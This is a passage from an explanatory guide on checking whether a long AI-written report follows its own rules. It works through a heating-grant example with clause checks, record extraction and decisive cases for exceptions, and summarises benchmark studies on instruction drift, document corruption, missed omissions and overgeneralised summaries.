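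In one task, the model writes a sales report. A script first sets the region, period, targets, products and sales staff. It then adds random tendencies, such as an unusually strong salesperson or a missed target, and generates transactions that reflect them. Finally, it calculates totals, averages and rankings from those transactions and pairs each result with a question, so the answers are known before any model writes the report.

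The printed example gives the model a table of transactions and 20 questions, including how many sales representatives met their targets, and asks for a report of about 1,024 words. A model judge then receives the report, the questions and the correct answers. For each question, the judge marks whether the report attempted an answer and whether that answer was correct. An unanswered question counts as incorrect.

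The task score is the harmonic mean of the coverage rate *a* and the correctness rate *b*, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A report with rates of 90% and 30% would score 45%, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. The harmonic mean limits how far a high rate can make up for a low one, but the score still combines all the questions, so readers can't tell from it which ones failed.

Xiao and colleagues tested 23 models, all released well before the systems of autumn 2026, on 5,600 samples each. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, 54.56 out of 100. Its average fell from 63.86 at a target length of 1,000 tokens to 42.28 at 8,000, while GPT-4o's fell from 56.18 to 25.03. On the sales report, the best model, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, scored only 35.67.

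The longer versions of a task also contained more data and more requirements, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote only about a fifth of the requested length at the highest setting, so these declines do not show that the models gradually stopped following their instructions. An analysis of 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B, in which GPT-5 labelled the failures and people checked the labels, is more informative. The most common failure, 30.4% of the total, was carrying out the easy parts of a prompt and ignoring harder constraints. In another 14.0%, the model followed instructions less well as the output grew longer, which is closer to drift.

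Even with fixed verifiers, a weak judge can make mistakes. When six models each judged the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, five gave it between 11.7 and 13.9 on the sales report, but the smallest gave it 21.7. On a news-writing task, where the judge had to apply rules of style, the scores ranged from 10.4 to 28.9. Questions with precomputed answers apparently leave less to the judge's discretion.

The heating authority can borrow the benchmark's central idea by writing a short program that calculates each project's share, cost and verdict from the application data and the fixed clause list before anyone reads the assessments. For Millbrook it would return a share of 45%, a cost of £2,850 and the panel as the verdict. The benchmark's test is narrower than a check of adherence to D1, because each sales question needs one correct answer somewhere in the report, while D1 has to hold in all 40 sections.

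### What a weighted score can hide

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, also break a request into parts, but combine them into a weighted score. Their benchmark, FAITHQA, contains 20,068 queries designed to expose when a model omits part of a request or answers a request the user never made. One query asks for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o named Magellan while acknowledging that he came from Portugal.

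To calculate the Constraint Score, a model first splits the query into single requirements and sorts them into three groups. Location, time, subject and action are mandatory, with a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important, with a weight of 2. Everything else is optional, with a weight of 1. The model then marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is

CS = 10 × Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

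where *w*ᵢ is the weight of requirement *i* and *s*ᵢ is its mark. Hao and colleagues regard a score of 9 or more as strong adherence.

The scoring undervalues exclusions because the optional group explicitly includes them. Scoring the heating report the same way, with O1 and R1 as actions, D1, T1 and T2 as qualifiers or quantities, and E1 as optional, would give weights that add up to 13. A report that ignored E1 in every small rural project would still score 12/13, or 9.2 out of 10, and count as strongly adherent. An exception usually covers few cases, so it looks minor, but it can reverse the verdict in every one of them.

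Average scores also hide failures. On the factual questions, GPT-4o had a mean score of 8.62 but met every requirement in only 49% of its answers. Llama-3-70B had a mean of 8.93 and met every requirement in 57%. The share of answers without any breach shows much more clearly how often something went wrong.

Hao and colleagues compared the Constraint Score with human scores for 1,000 responses. Its mean squared error was 0.50, which means it was typically off by about 0.7 points. A judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10 had a mean squared error of 4.72, or about 2.2 points. The Constraint Score was slightly lenient, on average 0.47 points higher than the human score.

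But the annotators had instructions to calculate the Constraint Score themselves, requirement by requirement. Their agreement with GPT-4o shows that the model can apply this method much as people do. It doesn't show that the weights are right, because the annotators used the same priorities. The comparison is also unfair to the simple judge, which used a different method. For a clause list, it is safer to record a separate result for each clause and leave any weighting to the final verdict.

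### Clauses without an exact test

Suppose the opening also contained the statements "Conditions on grants should be proportionate" and "Sections report tenants' views where appropriate". The first has a vague effect, since reasonable people can disagree about which conditions are proportionate. The second has a vague trigger, because it leaves the writer to decide when it applies.

Automated extraction tends to discard such statements. The filter in *Rubricon* skips requirements that are vague or can't be graded objectively. The extraction prompt in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of errors by research agents, also keeps only objective conditions. Leaving out the rest makes automatic scoring more reliable, but someone reviewing the heating report couldn't tell a discarded clause from one that nobody had breached. The list should keep both statements and label them as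 having no exact test.

A reviewer can still partly check a requirement such as "conditions must be proportionate". If two grants of similar size and risk carry very different conditions, the report should give a reason. A monitoring requirement that costs £20,000 on a £30,000 grant is clearly disproportionate. The authority can also supply a substitute test, for example that monitoring may cost at most 5% of a grant, which the reviewer records as an addition to the opening, not part of it. A sentence declaring the conditions proportionate doesn't prove that they are, just as reciting T1 at Millbrook would have proved nothing.

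If a clause requires tenants' views "where appropriate", leaving them out of one section does not breach it. But if the report includes them for the first 20 applications and never again, even though later applicants also supplied them, the reviewer has good reason to ask what changed.

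## Checking thresholds, definitions and decision rules passage by passage

Once the clause list is fixed, the reviewer can go through the heating report and run each clause's test wherever the clause applies. D1, T2 and R1 apply in all 40 sections. Suppose O1 does too, because every section contains a choice it covers, such as a condition on the grant. Suppose also that eight of the projects are rural with fewer than 50 homes. The share test then comes from E1 in those eight sections and from T1 in the other 32. The reviewer therefore runs 4 × 40 + 32 + 8 = 200 checks.

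A program can do some of these checks by searching the text. For most thresholds and decision rules, someone first has to turn the section into a structured record so that a program can redo the calculation. The remaining checks need a reader who understands the passage, and a model judge can be that reader.

### Searching the text with code

The simplest program looks for a pattern of words and compares what it finds with the clause list. For D1, it could find every sum of money directly before "a year after housing costs" and report any that isn't £24,000. At Millbrook it would find £28,000. This search takes very little computation and gives the same result every time.

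A code search works only if the wording of a breach is predictable. A search for wrong percentages near the words "share test" would miss the breach in the Millbrook section, which replaces the 60% with "a clear majority" and contains no percentages. The search for D1 would also wrongly flag a sentence like "The median household on the estate has £28,000 a year after housing costs", which describes the estate and sets no limit. Code searches therefore suit fixed wording, such as a required heading or a verdict that has to be one of three words. For other rules, an empty result doesn't show that the document complied.

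### Extracting a record and recomputing the verdict

Thresholds and decision rules are easier to check if one step does the reading and another does the arithmetic. A model or a person reads one section and fills in a record with fixed fields, and a program then applies the clauses to that record. For Millbrook the record would look like this:

| Field | Value | Evidence in the section |
|---|---|---|
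| Homes served | 120 | "120 flats on the Millbrook Estate" |
| Rural | Not stated | None |
| Income limit used | £28,000, after housing costs | "less than £28,000 a year after housing costs" |
| Homes counted as low-income | 66 | "66 of the 120 households" |
| Share required | More than half | "a clear majority" |
| Result of share test | Met | "the scheme meets the share test" |
| Cost per home | £2,850 | "£2,850 a flat" |
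| Cost limit used | £3,000 | "the limit of £3,000 a home" |
| Result of cost test | Met | "The cost is within the limit" |
| Verdict | Fund | "The recommendation is to fund the scheme" |

The program then takes the clauses in order:

1. D1 sets the income limit at £24,000 and the section uses £28,000, so the program reports a breach.
2. E1 covers only rural projects of fewer than 50 homes. Millbrook has 120, so the 60% in T1 applies whether or not the estate is rural.
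3. The section's own figures give 66/120 = 55%, which is below 60%. The section treats the test as met, so the program reports a breach of T1.
4. The cost of £2,850 is below £3,000, which agrees with the section.
5. The section treats both tests as met and recommends funding, which is correct under R1.
6. With the share test corrected to "not met", R1 sends the scheme to the panel, so the recommendation to fund it is wrong.

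The reviewer needs both step 5 and step 6, although they look similar. A program that compared only the final verdicts would find one error at Millbrook and might attribute it to R1, which the section applied correctly. It would also miss every section that used £28,000 but happened to reach the right verdict.

The reviewer can also check the section's figures by running the calculation on the application data. If a section misreports the survey but reasons correctly from the wrong figure, it passes with its own numbers and fails with the application data. The reviewer should record that as a factual error, not as a breach of a clause.

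### When the record is wrong

Suppose the section on application 12 reads: "The project would insulate 80 homes at £2,400 a home. In the survey, 52 households have under £24,000 a year after housing costs, and 44 of them have children. The scheme meets both tests and should receive funding." This is correct, since 52/80 is 65%. But if the model filling in the record enters 44 as the number of low-income homes, the program calculates 55%, finds that the section treats the share test as met, and reports a breach of T1. The program gives the same T1 report, with the same 55%, for Millbrook, where the breach is real, so its output can't be used to tell a real breach from a misread figure.

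The opposite error is to miss a breach. If the extracting model has the clause list in its prompt, it may enter the correct income limit at Millbrook, £24,000, even if the section uses a different figure. The prompt should therefore ask which income limit the section uses, without giving the correct one.

Requiring a quotation for every value helps with both errors. A program can confirm that the quotation occurs word for word in the section and contains the number in the record. This would expose the invented £24,000 at Millbrook, but not the 44 in application 12, which comes from a real sentence about the right households. To catch the second error, a second model can fill in the record independently and a person can settle any differences, or a person can read the quoted sentence before accepting a breach.

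That last step is worth doing because extraction errors add up. Forty records with ten fields each contain 400 values, so a 1% error rate (an invented figure) would make about four of them wrong. Not all four would change a result, but if the report had only one real breach, false alarms could still outnumber it.

### A judge with one clause and one passage

O1 has no number to extract. A person or a model has to judge it by reading the passage, because whether a condition on a grant serves lower bills or lower carbon depends on the reasons given there. The judge should receive the exact words of O1, the test for O1 from the clause list, and one section of the report. It then chooses "followed", "breached", "does not apply" or "cannot tell", and quotes the words that support its choice.

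Suppose a section recommends a heat-pump grant on condition that the landlord removes every gas boiler, "since this achieves the largest cut in emissions". The judge can quote that reason as evidence that the section pursued the rival objective. If another section only recommends loft insulation, which serves both aims, the right answer is "cannot tell", and the judge needs that option to avoid having to guess.

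Unlike a question about the whole report, the narrow task doesn't let a strong section elsewhere make up for a breach in this one, and a person can check the answer by reading a single quotation. But a quotation only proves that the words are in the text. If a section states the 60% rule and then accepts a majority, a careless judge could quote that statement as evidence that the section followed T1. The instructions should therefore ask for the sentence where the section reaches its result. A dropped exception is even harder to check, because the judge would have to notice missing text, which it can't quote.

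| Method | Best suited to | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | Fixed wording and stated limits | The same phrase used for another purpose | A rule expressed in different words |
| Extraction and recomputation | T1, T2, R1 and the income limit in D1 | A misread figure | Anything the record has no field for |
| Judge with one clause | O1 and loose uses of a defined term | A strained reading of a harmless sentence | A recited rule mistaken for an applied one |

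### The substitution test for definitions

D1 applies wherever the report counts or describes low-income homes, but many of those passages don't state an income limit. The reviewer checks them with the substitution test, replacing the term with its defined meaning and asking whether the sentence still holds.

| Original words | After substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "low-income families are a clear majority of those who would benefit" | "families with under £24,000 a year after housing costs are a clear majority of those who would benefit" | False at Millbrook, where they make up 45% |
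| "National figures show that low-income households often use prepayment meters" | "National figures show that households with under £24,000 a year after housing costs often use prepayment meters" | Unsupported unless the national figures use the same limit |
| "The Low-Income Tenants' Forum supports the scheme" | No sensible sentence | A name, so D1 does not apply |

Someone who has only the Millbrook section can tell that the substituted sentence lacks support, because the section's figure of 66 households belongs to a different limit. They would need the survey to tell that the sentence is false.

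Substitution also turns a breach of a definition into an ordinary factual error. Singh's fact-checker, which compares single claims with the source files, would probably accept the original claim about low-income families because it includes no limit. After substitution, the claim includes a limit, and the survey contradicts the claim. A program can make the substitution and pass the new sentence to such a fact-checker, which can work without D1.

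The substitution test can miss some errors. If 90% of the households on an estate had incomes under £24,000, the statement that most of them were low-income would still hold after substitution, even if the writer had used a £28,000 limit. The income-limit field in the record shows that error. The test can also miss synonyms, because a section could base its share test on "hard-up families" and never use the defined term. The reviewer can then run the test in reverse. If the argument works only when "hard-up" means "low-income", D1 and its £24,000 limit apply to the sentence.

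### A test of parsers against general measures

A study of repeated editing provides some of the best evidence for comparing structured records rather than overall impressions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark covering 52 professional domains, including recipes, accounting and crystallography. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related but unneeded files meant to distract the model.

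Every task is reversible. In one, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by category of expense. In a fresh session, the model then merges those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the researchers can measure errors by comparing the documents before and after this round trip, without writing a reference answer. They chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, starting each round trip from the document the previous one produced.

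Each domain has its own parser, a program that turns text into a structured record so that documents can be compared. The recipe parser separates ingredients, steps and tips. A second program compares the two records, weighting ingredients 40%, steps 40% and tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g can lower the score severely, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g has no effect. The extraction step in the heating report follows the same principle, but that report compares the extracted text with a rule instead of an earlier version.

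The researchers tested 19 models. These are the scores for six of them, where 100 means that the model preserved everything the parser measures:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

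The frontier models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 25% on average by the end, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones, as the results for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 show. Python code was an exception to the losses, and 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of it. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 suggests that the models of autumn 2026, which are newer than all those tested, may lose considerably less.

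The losses came mostly in sudden drops. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss, yet 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none. The stronger models tended to alter content rather than delete it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the loss. If someone asked a model to reorganise the finished heating report by landlord, counting the sections afterwards would reveal little, and a spot check of five sections could easily miss the one whose income limit had changed.

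Final scores also varied with document length, distracting files and tools. In a smaller experiment with five domains and no distracting files, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. In the main setting, removing the distracting files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

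The most relevant result for someone designing a checker is a comparison of the parsers with general-purpose measures. The researchers scored 9,851 reconstructed documents by text overlap, by semantic similarity, and with two model judges that rated equivalence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 as a judge agreed best with the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.634. That figure includes documents that had lost much of their text, which are easy to mark down. Among the roughly 4,600 documents within 20% of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.474.

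Squaring 0.474 gives about 0.22, which is the source of the paper's statement that generic measures, including a model judge, capture at most 25% of the variance in the parser-based score. This limit holds only for these harder documents, and the same calculation over the whole sample gives 40%. Model judges also tended to overrate documents that looked intact but contained serious errors. The Millbrook section, with one wrong income limit in fluent prose, is the sort of text that such a judge would overrate.

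This is good evidence against asking a judge to score a whole document with one number, but much weaker evidence against asking it about a single clause. GPT-5.4 had to reduce every difference between two documents to one score, which is closer to a holistic review than to a question about D1. The comparison also treats the parser's score as correct, although a parser can't detect changes in anything it doesn't extract. The researchers tested for this by removing parts of documents and checking that the score fell in proportion, but they acknowledge that some errors probably still go undetected.

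Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall ability. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the paper, and the loss in Python as under 1%. The note adds that the score doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction, and that the simple tools tested don't represent production systems, which can add verification loops and domain-specific software. That is a fair limit on the findings, though the note doesn't measure how much those additions help.

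Most importantly, the study tests repeated editing rather than first drafting. Its documents have no opening rules for later sections to follow, so the 25% figure doesn't estimate how often a new report departs from its own rules. The result still gives the heating authority a reason to repeat the checks after every round of editing, because a model tidying up the report may change an income limit that was correct at the last check.

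### Rule violations and conflicts as separate tasks

Researchers who train models on long documents treat breaking a rule and contradicting another passage as different problems. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, May 2026) describes 22,965 training samples in which a program scores each answer and the model learns from the score. The tasks draw on *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens in English and Chinese.

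In the rule-violation task, the model checks a designated part of the document against specific rules and lists the numbers of the violated terms. Chen and colleagues class this as needing partial context, because the evidence is mostly in one place. The conflict-location task needs the full context, because the model has to find articles that contradict each other anywhere in the text and list them in pairs, such as "A1 B2". In a third task, the model receives several tables and a formula, and has to answer "No Error" or list the numbers of the inconsistent records.

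All three tasks have counterparts in the heating report. Checking D1 at Millbrook is a rule-violation task, comparing two sections is a conflict-location task, and recalculating a verdict resembles the formula task, except that a program does the arithmetic instead of the model.

The score for the violation and conflict tasks is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of real breaches that the model reports) and precision (the share of its reports that are real). If seven sections breach D1 and a checker lists eight, of which six are right, its recall is 6/7, its precision is 6/8 and its F1 is 0.80. A model can't earn a high score by reporting everything, because a checker that listed all 40 sections would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.30. For the authority, though, F1 gives recall too little weight, since a person can dismiss a false alarm within a minute, while a missed breach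 could release £342,000.

Lv and colleagues report that training on their data raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 53.0 to 62.2 on six long-context benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure skills such as answering questions and calculating from documents, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at finding violations. The samples scored with F1 also include tasks such as matching citations and finding misspellings.

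When building their benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that people were more reliable at judging whether a proposed answer was correct, and that models were better at producing a wide range of candidates. Annotators therefore checked the existing answers for mistakes, then looked through five models' answers for anything missing. The same division of labour suits the heating report, with models proposing breaches and a person confirming them.

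### 200 checks or 780 pairs

A reviewer without a clause list could look for conflicts by comparing every section with every other. For *n* sections that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 40 × 39/2 = 780 for the heating report. Each comparison involves two sections, so a judge would do 1,560 section readings, compared with 200 for the clause checks. Extraction reduces the 200 to 80, plus any substitution tests, because one reading of each section supplies the record for D1, the share test, T2 and R1, and a second reading covers O1.

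The gap widens as the report gets longer, because the number of clause checks grows in proportion to the number of sections, while the number of pairs of sections grows roughly with its square. At five clause checks per section, a report of 11 sections needs 55 comparisons with either method. A report of 80 sections needs 400 clause checks or 3,160 comparisons between pairs.

At this scale, the time a person spends on false alarms is a bigger obstacle than the price of running the model. Laban and colleagues paid between $4 and $5 per 1,000 judgments with GPT-5.4, and their documents were much longer than two sections of the heating report, so 780 comparisons would cost less than $4. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of its comparisons (again an invented rate), the clause checks would produce four false alarms and the pairs about 16.

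Comparing pairs of sections is also a poor way to find a broken clause. If the last seven of the 40 sections use £28,000, then 33 × 7 = 231 of the 780 pairs contain one section with each limit, and the judge could report the same drift 231 times without establishing which limit was right. If all 40 sections used £28,000, comparing pairs would find nothing, while the clause checks would report 40 breaches of D1.

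A contradiction about something the opening doesn't control shows up only when sections are compared in pairs. Suppose the section on application 9 says a housing association has no staff to manage building work, and the section on application 27 praises the same association's experienced project team. Both sections can follow all six clauses. The same is true if two applications claim the same 25 flats, or if two almost identical projects receive very different grant conditions, each with a reason that fits O1.

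The reviewer can find many of these without reading all 780 pairs. If each record includes the addresses and the assumed price of electricity, a program can compare every pair of sections on those points with little computation. To find contradictions in the prose, the reviewer can compare only sections that share a subject. If ten landlords had each submitted four applications, comparing each landlord's sections with one another would take 60 comparisons in total. That would catch the conflicting descriptions of the housing association, but not a contradiction between two landlords' sections about, say, how long the same model of heat pump lasts.

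## Finding dropped exceptions and a replaced objective

Most of the checks so far start from something on the page, such as an income limit, a percentage or a stated reason. A dropped exception or a replaced objective can leave nothing like that to check. Every sentence in a section that drops an exception may look right, and a report can apply every explicit rule correctly while pursuing a different objective. To find either failure, the reviewer has to work out which passages it would have changed.

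Suppose the section on application 11 reads:

> The project would improve 30 homes at £2,700 each. In the survey, 15 households have under £24,000 a year after housing costs. That is 50%, below the 60% required, so the project meets the cost test but not the share test and should go to the panel.

But the application form gives an address in a village, so E1 applies and the authority should fund the project. A record extracted from this section wouldn't reveal the error, because the section never mentions that the project is rural, so that field would be blank. The field was also blank for Millbrook, but the verdict there didn't depend on it.

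### Calculating where an exception changes the verdict

The reviewer therefore has to take the conditions of the exception from the application data, not from the report. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select every project within E1's scope, meaning rural projects with at most 49 homes.
2. Calculate each project's verdict twice, once with the 40% threshold and once with 60%, and leave all other clauses unchanged.
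3. Mark the projects whose two verdicts differ. These are the decisive cases for E1.
4. Compare the report's verdict in each decisive case with the one calculated under E1, then read the reasons.

In symbols, if V(x) is the verdict on project x under all the clauses and V′(x) is the verdict without E1, the decisive cases are those where V(x) ≠ V′(x). For the heating report, the calculation might give these results:

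| Application | Homes | Low-income homes | Cost per home | Verdict with E1 | Verdict without E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 18 (75%) | £2,600 | Fund | Fund |
| 8 | 40 | 26 (65%) | £3,150 | Panel | Panel |
| **11** | 30 | 15 (50%) | £2,700 | Fund | Panel |
| 16 | 45 | 14 (31%) | £2,450 | Panel | Panel |
| 20 | 20 | 14 (70%) | £2,980 | Fund | Fund |
| **23** | 48 | 27 (56%) | £3,300 | Panel | Reject |
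| **29** | 25 | 10 (40%) | £2,900 | Fund | Panel |
| 38 | 35 | 7 (20%) | £3,400 | Reject | Reject |

E1 applies in all eight sections but is decisive only in applications 11, 23 and 29, where the low-income share is at least 40% but under 60%. The cost doesn't affect which cases are decisive, because R1 depends on how many tests a project meets, and changing the result of the share test always changes that number.

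A report that left out E1 but made no other mistakes would reach the right verdict in 37 of the 40 applications, or 92.5%. It would be right in five of the eight sections where E1 applies, and in none of the three decisive cases. Such a report's overall score rises as decisive cases become rarer. With only one, it would score 97.5%.

The other five sections still count as applicable passages. If the section on application 3 states that 75% exceeds "the 60% required", it breaches E1, even though the verdict is right. If it states only that 75% meets the share test, the reviewer can't tell which threshold was used and should record that. In a decisive case, the verdict is evidence of which threshold was used, even if the section never states one.

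A correct verdict still doesn't prove that the section used E1. Application 23, at 56%, would also pass the share test under the lax majority rule from the Millbrook section, while application 29, at exactly 40%, would fail. Different cases reveal different mistakes, so the reviewer should decide which mistake to test for before choosing the sections to read.

Mistakes can also hide one another. The verdict at Millbrook is wrong only because the section breaks both D1 and T1. A program that changes one clause at a time would miss that case, so it should also change clauses in pairs.

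Some sections mention an exception but get it wrong, for example by extending E1 to rural projects of fewer than 100 homes. A reviewer who only checks whether a section mentions E1 could miss this error. *Beyond Omission* (2026), a study of model answers in Bengali and English, scores missing content separately from incorrect or insufficient content. Counting only omissions would likewise have missed a clear deficit in Bengali for two open-weight models.

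### When there are too few decisive cases

If no small rural project had a share between 40% and 60%, a report could ignore E1 and still get every verdict right. The authority could keep those verdicts, but it wouldn't know whether the same system would follow E1 in the next funding round. Even three cases are too few to estimate an error rate with any precision.

Before the model writes the report, the authority can add invented applications to the batch, and afterwards delete their sections. Applications close to the limits of an exception are the most useful:

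| Invented application | Correct share-test result | Mistake that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, 49 homes, 25 low-income | Met | E1 dropped |
| Rural, 50 homes, 25 low-income | Not met | E1 extended to projects of 50 homes |
| Urban, 30 homes, 15 low-income | Not met | The word "rural" dropped from E1 |
| Rural, 30 homes, 12 low-income | Met | "At least 40%" read as "more than 40%" |

Dropping E1 would also reverse the result of the last case, so a wrong answer there suggests a misread threshold only if the model gets the first case right.

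*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, includes instructions for writing finance texts that are likely to lead a summariser to overgeneralise. Each text must contain at least three or four claims, all with a narrow scope, such as one region, period or group of clients. The instructions also call for easy control texts without traps. The heating authority needs controls too, such as a small rural project with a 75% share. If the model gets those wrong as well, the problem probably isn't E1.

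Another method is to change one fact in a real application and have the model write the report again. Application 11 is rural and should be funded, but if it were urban, it should go to the panel. If the model sends both versions to the panel, its verdict doesn't depend on the project being rural. As a control, the authority can reword the application without changing any facts, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

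*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) shows the need for that control. It used a similar method to detect omissions in summaries, changing one fact in the source and measuring how much less probable a model found the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. The method was tested on 80 pairs of summaries with four open-weight models (Falcon-7B, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). Given a summary with an omission and a complete one, it had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking the incomplete one as more likely to have an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

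Much of that success came from sensitivity to wording. A simpler version of the method, with one changed fact per test, scored between 71% and 78%. Subtracting the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning lowered the score to between 59% and 62%.

These reruns test the writing system, not the report that the authority already has. The altered application should keep its place in a full batch of 40 to reproduce the original conditions. A model that receives application 11 alone, directly after the six clauses, has an easier task than one that has already written ten sections.

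### How well models notice missing text

Several studies suggest that models are unusually bad at noticing what is missing from a report, although it would be simpler to give a model judge the report and ask.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy from which they had deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers. The models had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, and both versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. These are the F1 scores (in per cent) for six of the models:

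| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |

A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line. Models could also find added text easily. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without thinking), GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick all scored nearly 99.5%. The same three models scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% at finding missing lines of poetry. The comparison isn't quite even, because a *Harry Potter* line stands out in a poem more than a missing line does.

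Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions partly because of the attention mechanism, since a deletion leaves no words to attend to. When the researchers put the marker "<missing line>" in each gap, the average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama-4-Maverick. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would help any reader by showing where to look.

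Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single dropped exception would be hard to find. But the researchers ran no significance tests, and the newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so today's models may do much better at comparing two versions. The heating report is harder to check because there is no complete version of the section on application 11 to compare against.

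*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to that situation. It tested whether model judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves out something from the consultation. The researchers took complete notes and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. The judges read the transcript and the note. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the complete note, where 0.5 is chance.

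Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. On single notes, none of the eight flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. One version with separate steps found 24.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single-prompt version found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere. A report that recites E1 in its summary but ignores it in application 11 might mislead a judge in the same way.

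For the heating report, the judge should therefore answer "Does the section on application 11 use the 40% threshold?" instead of "Is anything missing?" Even this more specific question would be a fallback. In the clinical study, the judge had to identify the facts itself and still missed most omissions. The authority's program can list the eight E1 cases exactly and compare the verdicts in the three decisive ones, so nobody has to notice that something is missing. People may be less prone to overlooking omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

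### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

Writers are especially likely to drop exceptions when they restate a rule briefly. The heating report might end with an executive summary that says, "Projects had to serve at least 60% low-income homes." This sounds like T1, but it is wrong for small rural projects. A writing system can also drop exceptions from summaries it makes for its own use.

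Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it made one of three changes:

- It replaced a statement about specific people or quantities with a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
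- It moved a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

In one example, the original reported that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for this group, leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

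The table shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts introduced a broader conclusion. The "accuracy prompt" told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

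The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, although it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the heating report's writer to "be accurate" therefore doesn't replace telling it to keep E1, though the study didn't test whether naming a specific qualification works better.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so a summary can be short without dropping the limits on a conclusion.

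These rates probably overstate the risk to a clause like E1. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a broader conclusion, but it doesn't remove a condition as definite as "fewer than 50 homes". All ten models are from March 2025 or earlier, and they were summarising other people's texts rather than following their own rules.

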